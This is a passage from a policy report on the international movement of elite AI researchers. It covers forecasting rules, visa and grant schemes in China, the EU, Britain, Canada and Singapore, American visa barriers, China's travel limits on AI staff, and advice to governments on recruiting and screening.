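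Companies may come to need far fewer people. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which an organization of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. China's main advantage, its large number of graduates, would then be much less important, because AI agents could do what most of them do. Access to chips and the strongest models would matter more, which currently favors American companies. But a Chinese company that lacks a particular kind of specialist could use AI to fill the gap, and would have less need to recruit one from California.

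The opposite possibility is that a few experts with plenty of compute become more valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees progress from carrying out tasks that others define, to designing their own approach to a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. AI has advanced quickly at the first stage. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Choosing the right problem is closer to what Lizzi Lee worried the United States loses when a Chinese scientist leaves.

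Good judgment could become worth more if AI agents let researchers test more ideas. In an invented example, one researcher's ideas work 20 percent of the time and a better researcher's work 30 percent of the time. If each tests 50 ideas a year, the better one has 5 more successes. If AI agents let each test 1,000, the better one has 100 more. But testing 20 times as many ideas may take nearly 20 times as much compute, so the better researcher is worth that much more only to an employer who can supply the compute. The biotech finding that recruits need resources to be productive would then apply even more strongly to AI.

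Experts would lose their advantage if AI learned to choose problems as well as the best people do, so their value could rise for several years and then fall quickly. For now, high pay suggests that companies still find top researchers scarce, and The Decoder reports that human review of AI's work is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Automation may also make expertise harder to move. An engineer who has spent two years directing a company's private AI agents can take her judgment to Beijing, but she has to leave the agents and the compute behind. Like a biologist who moves to a country without the right equipment, she would be less useful to her new employer, unless its own models were nearly as good.

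This question might soon matter less. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who works at METR but did not work on its study, argues that the most obvious extrapolation from the study's results leads to AI far beyond human ability within a year, if each gain in speed helps to produce the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is about twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much. If she is right, a forecast of where human AI researchers will work in 2032 has little value. But the same evidence is consistent with slower outcomes, since compute could become the limit, and METR says that much of what it saw has several plausible interpretations.

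### Rules for forecasters

The percentages below are judgments about how likely each rule is to hold up, since nobody has tested rules like these on past forecasts.

1. To forecast a country's share of AI researchers, multiply origin by home retention and ignore recruitment programs. If both Chinese figures rise half as fast in the next three years as in the last three, origin will reach about 62.5 percent and retention 75 percent, which gives China about 47 percent of NeurIPS authors in 2028. It is about 85 percent likely that the share will be higher than the 41 percent of 2025. A visa dispute or a boycott of the conference is the likeliest way for this to fail, because Chinese researchers would then publish elsewhere without having moved.

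2. Expect most researchers who have settled abroad to stay there. The group followed from 2019 lost fewer than 2 percent of its members a year to China. A range of 5 to 20 percent for the next six years seems about 75 percent likely to contain the true figure for established researchers. Recent graduates probably return more often, and there is too little evidence to give a range for them.

3. When a government announces money for AI returnees, don't change the forecast for its companies unless the offer includes compute. Biotech's best-known founders came home without awards, and AI companies can easily outbid a city. Confidence is about 80 percent for companies and closer to 50 percent for universities, where awards did bring back young biologists.

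4. Give a recruit's new employer more weight than the recruit's reputation. The Chinese award winners gained most of their advantage from funding and staff, and DeepSeek blamed a weakness in its own model on compute. This rule deserves about 85 percent confidence, though it will sometimes miss a person who finds a way to use fewer chips.

5. Assume that a published method will reach capable companies in other countries within a year. Moonshot took seven months to release a model similar in design to DeepSeek's, and a few months to take up Muon. Confidence is about 90 percent. For a method that a company keeps secret but has shown to work, a year is also a reasonable guess, with about 60 percent confidence, because it rests mainly on DeepSeek's response to o1.

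6. Check individually what the most senior movers go on to lead. Yang was one of only ten people in the 2019 group who left for China. It is about 70 percent likely that a few people will account for most of the effect of any group of 30 recruits, but predicting which people is close to guesswork.

7. Look for results from an AI recruit within two years, and lower confidence in any forecast that depends on counting people beyond about 2028. The first part comes from the speed at which companies release models and deserves about 70 percent confidence. The second rests on the acceleration that METR measured. It is about 80 percent likely that the number of researchers will say less about a country's AI ability in 2030 than it does today, but only about even odds that the best individual experts will be worth less by then.

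## What can governments do to attract or keep AI researchers?

Governments can do most by keeping the AI researchers who already study or work in their country. That requires predictable visas, secure jobs and access to compute. Recruiting from abroad makes a large difference mainly in small countries. Most schemes launched since 2025 are too new to have results, so the biotech record is still the best guide to which ones will work.

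### Visas and grants for newcomers

China announced a new K visa for young foreign scientists in August 2025. It offers easier terms on entries and length of stay than the 12 existing ordinary visas, according to the Beijing government's *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025). Applicants need at least a bachelor's degree, according to the Shanghai government's *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025), but they don't need a job offer.

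China's K visa officially started on October 1, 2025. Nearly three months later, Wilde (2025), in *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?*, found that the official application centers didn't list it and that embassies had published no procedures. Wilde notes that China took four years to make an earlier visa for skilled foreigners usable. K visa holders would also have to switch to a work visa before taking a long-term job. Nobody seems to have published the number of K visas issued. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported that China was still struggling to recruit foreign AI researchers.

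Even if the K visa worked, larger obstacles would remain. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* notes that few foreigners in China get permanent status and that most workplaces use Mandarin. The visa also does nothing to attract Chinese citizens abroad, who don't need one and are the people China has usually managed to recruit.

For them, China relies on Qiming's signing bonuses and on grants. The National Natural Science Foundation's fund for young scientists overseas offers 1 million to 3 million yuan over three years to those who move to China full time. The foundation is also expanding its ordinary grants. It will fund nearly 70,000 projects this year, with a jump in support for young scientists, according to Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*.

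Some prominent people have accepted Chinese offers. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. But it lists only people who moved, so it can't show how many scientists turned China down.

Canada, the European Union and Britain have also announced money for scientists who are willing to move.

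| Scheme | Announced | Money | Intended recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Europe (EU) | May 2025 | €500 million for 2025–27 | No fixed number |
| Global Talent Fund (Britain) | June 2025 | £54 million over five years | 60 to 80 |
| Talent attraction strategy (Canada) | December 2025 | C$1.7 billion | More than 1,000 |

These schemes cover many fields, so AI researchers will get only part of the money. Canada has announced at least 64 research chairs under its strategy. It also has an older program just for AI, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which began in 2017 as part of a C$125 million national AI strategy. The program has supported more than 120 researchers, including some who already worked in Canada.

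Singapore offers AI visiting professorships, which let a researcher keep a main job abroad. In 2023 it also set a target to triple its AI practitioners to 15,000. Most practitioners apply existing models in places such as banks and hospitals, so Singapore could reach that target without gaining any leading researchers.

The Carnegie Endowment study of the 2025 NeurIPS conference is too early to show whether the new schemes worked, because authors had to submit their papers that May, but it provides a baseline. Between 2022 and 2025, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th in the ranking of institutions, and Nanyang Technological University rose from 29th to 16th. Full-time faculty and students probably account for most of these gains, since the visiting professorships had barely begun. ETH Zurich and Oxford, the top European institutions, dropped out of the ranking.

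### American barriers

Most of the elite AI researchers working in the United States earned their undergraduate degrees abroad, and the U.S. government has made it harder for others to come. President Trump's May 2020 order bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the government links to the Chinese military. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, estimated in 2021 that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate programs in science and engineering each year.

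President Biden kept President Trump's 2020 order barring some Chinese graduate students and researchers, which is probably one reason more Chinese researchers now stay in China. The order screens applicants by where they have studied or worked, so it can exclude a student with a harmless project and admit one from another university who plans to work on something sensitive.

In July 2026 the Trump administration moved to limit student visas to four years (Chen 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). The administration said the changes would reduce visa fraud and strengthen national security, while legal experts condemned them (Quaggin 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*). An American doctorate in science usually takes five or six years, so doctoral students would presumably have to ask for more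 time partway through. Many would accept that, but a student who could go to a Canadian university instead might not.

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, for people outside the country. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. A company that pays an AI researcher millions can easily afford the fee, but for a university hiring a postdoc it is more than a year's salary. The fee doesn't apply to foreign students who graduate in the United States and take jobs there, so it hurts recruitment from abroad much more than it hurts the American stay rate.

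People who already have American jobs can have trouble getting back into the country after they travel. Hindustan Times' *US Congressman Ro Khanna flags US visa delays* (2026) reported in late November that skilled workers were stuck abroad for months while they waited for visa interviews. A researcher who runs that risk by attending a conference or visiting a sick parent abroad has a good reason to look for work elsewhere.

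Chinese enrollment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon. His figures by field imply that it had fallen 28 percent, to about 266,000, by 2024–25. Almost 63,000 of the students that year were in mathematics or computer science. The pandemic and improvements in Chinese universities explain some of the drop, so American policy can't be the only cause.

### Chinese limits on leaving

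China has begun to restrict AI researchers' travel. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. China had long had similar rules for academics and managers at state-owned companies, but *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) says that applying them to private AI companies was new. It also reports that the government ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus.

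By late September, the travel limits had widened to some executives' spouses and children, who needed approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026). It was unclear whether the rule covered the families of all restricted researchers. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and there is no public list of the people affected.

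A separate, public regulation has been in force since September 15. It allows officials to stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security, according to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The regulation limits some other exit bans to three years but sets no time limit for this one. Officials also don't have to tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security, so an engineer might first hear of it at the airport.

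The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), doesn't mention the technology clause. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn only from cases how China uses its broad new powers (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). On paper, the regulation applies only to people who have broken a rule, but the reported approval system also covers people who have done nothing wrong.

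Exit limits probably keep some valuable know-how in China, but they also make Chinese jobs less attractive. A Google researcher considering a job at DeepSeek, for example, may have a house in California that their spouse wants to visit. According to InternetUA's summary, Bloomberg's report concluded that ambitious specialists might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. If they leave before they become important enough to restrict, China could lose them permanently.

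The limits could easily backfire. If they deterred ten of the roughly 30 people who move from American AI laboratories to Chinese companies each year, they would have to keep ten equally good researchers from leaving to make up for the loss. Damien Ma, who ran the Carnegie study, has argued that in keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks".

### Lessons from biotech

Early-career posts are usually a better use of public money than hiring star scientists, judging by the results in China and Canada. New AI professors could earn far more at a company, so governments have to compete on other things, such as job security and the freedom to choose problems and publish results. Hiring a star makes more sense where there is little existing research.

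In the Thousand Talents program, part-time appointments attracted better scientists than full-time ones. Part-time appointments may work better in AI than in biology, since a visiting professor can look at code and results from another continent. But few companies want their senior researchers to take second jobs, so these appointments will mostly go to professors. Saudi Arabia's experience suggests measuring what visitors do instead of how famous they are. For example, Singapore could report how many doctoral students its visiting professors supervise jointly with local faculty, and where those students work afterward.

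Steady funding matters as much as the amount, as recruits in Canada and Singapore found when their guaranteed money shrank or ended. AI research also requires money for compute. Britain's fund works out at £675,000 to £900,000 per recruit. Spending all of the larger sum, roughly $1.2 million, on compute at $2 per chip-hour would buy about 600,000 chip-hours and leave nothing for salaries. That is a fifth of what DeepSeek's final V3 training run used. Universities would get more from a shared national computing center, with guaranteed time for each group, than from small separate budgets. Such a center needs new chips every few years, so a permanent budget would be more useful than a single large purchase.

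The choice between recruiting abroad and keeping local graduates depends mostly on a country's size, because a recruitment program can change a small country's position in AI but makes almost no difference to a large one's. The Carnegie figures, scaled up to the whole NeurIPS conference, imply that about 680 authors work in Singapore and 10,400 in China. Thirty extra recruits would increase Singapore's total by more than 4 percent and China's by 0.3 percent.

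### Advice for a small country

A small country should recruit a few researchers who can build groups, and give them permanent posts, students and a guaranteed share of a national computing center. It can't cover all of AI, so it should choose areas where it already has some good people or unusual data, such as hospital records. It should also decide visa applications within weeks and give spouses the right to work, because family often affects a move, as it did when Ashley Hammond moved to Catalonia.

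Part-time professors are a good supplement because they connect local students with leading laboratories. A government that pays for students to go abroad should let them work there for a few years before they return, since Chinese companies gained more from work experience abroad than from foreign degrees.

Small countries also have a chance to attract researchers put off by the United States and China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that Australia and its partners should compete through better funding, a sense of public purpose and careful research security, without copying China's controls. This is sensible, but a sense of purpose won't be enough for a researcher who can't get chips. A government that can't afford much compute would do better to support theory, evaluation or research on small models.

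### Advice for China

China already keeps most of the elite AI researchers it educates. Its best investment is steady grants and independent posts for young researchers, so the increase in funding for young scientists is probably more useful than larger signing bonuses. The biotech record also suggests reducing the influence of personal connections on grants, because that influence deterred senior scientists.

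China should also limit its travel restrictions to a small, clearly defined group and give each restriction a written reason and an end date. A returnee could then know before accepting a job whether it would mean giving up foreign travel. Vague rules will deter some of the researchers China is trying to recruit, though officials may prefer such rules because they deter more people.

To attract foreign researchers, China should make permanent residence easier to get and create more research jobs where people can work in English. Making it easier to enter the country won't be enough.

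### Advice for the United States

The United States should concentrate on keeping researchers, because it already has the ones other governments are trying to recruit. Scaling up the Carnegie sample gives an estimate of about 5,700 NeurIPS authors who work there and have first degrees from other countries. If one in 20 left, the country would lose almost 290 people, nearly ten times the number of moves to China that recruiters counted.

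Most of the necessary changes are administrative and cost little compared with grants. Simon recommends faster and more predictable visa processing, a clearer path to permanent residence for science graduates, and visas for entrepreneurs. Sheehan and Zhuang also want more research funding for foreign graduate students and better preparation for AI work in American high schools. School reform would take well over a decade to produce researchers, so it can't replace visas.

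Temporary permits that let foreign students work after graduating deserve particular protection. According to Simon, almost a quarter of the people using the version for science graduates in 2023 came from China. Ending that version would push new graduates out of the country just when they are deciding where to settle. Exempting universities from the H-1B fee would be another cheap improvement.

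### Screening or openness?

People who want tighter screening point out that even a few individuals can take very valuable methods with them. Few established Chinese researchers have left the United States for China, but one who did founded Moonshot. Linwei Ding stole secrets from Google, and an employee who takes only what she remembers is much harder to stop. On this view, a high average stay rate is not very reassuring if the most important researchers leave.

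Supporters of openness reply that restrictions mostly affect people who would have stayed and contributed. Simon accepts that theft is a real problem, but argues that broad limits would shrink American laboratories and encourage China to rely on its own researchers. He also thinks Americans would know less about Chinese research without cooperation. The US investigations seem to have driven away some scientists and made others less productive, which supports part of his case.

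A simple calculation favors openness to Chinese students. Suppose the United States had turned away all 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 group when they were students, and all of them had stayed in China. China would have 100 researchers without American training instead of ten with it. Turning them away would have held China back only if the training made each researcher more than ten times as valuable. The United States would also have lost the 87 who stayed. Some of the 100 would have gone to Canada or Britain instead, which makes the case for screening a little stronger. But when they applied for student visas, nobody could have known which ten would leave for China. Yang Zhilin arrived as a new graduate with no American secrets.

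Simon's compromise is to screen projects instead of nationalities and to apply stricter rules only in defined areas, such as military uses of AI. That could work for government-funded research, but the most valuable AI methods are inside companies, where a visa officer can't judge who will see them. The companies can protect those methods by limiting access and watching for unusual copying, whatever an employee's nationality. This wouldn't stop anyone from leaving with what they know, but neither would a visa ban once the person has been hired.

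Restrictions in the US and China may end up affecting ordinary researchers more than famous ones. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), which summarizes a feature by the broadcaster CNA, cites an analyst named Li at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Li predicts that elite researchers will still find ways to move, while students and mid-career engineers will find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, apparently meaning the know-how that people pick up by working together. China's travel limits are an exception, because they apply to elite researchers first.

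Better data could settle much of this dispute. The State Department knows whom it has refused under the 2020 order, and researchers could compare those people with similar students it admitted. If most of the refused students went on to do equally good work in China, the order has deprived the United States of talent without slowing China down. The case for the order would be much stronger if the refused students fell well behind.

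The American stay rate also needs updating, because the 2019 group had settled before many of the current restrictions. A study of people who finished AI doctorates between 2023 and 2026 would show whether recent graduates are still staying. To measure how much knowledge people take with them when they move, researchers could compare Chinese companies that hired from leading American laboratories with similar companies that didn't. If the first group's models improved much more within a year or two, that would support tighter controls on the few people with access to the most valuable methods, but it wouldn't justify keeping out students.
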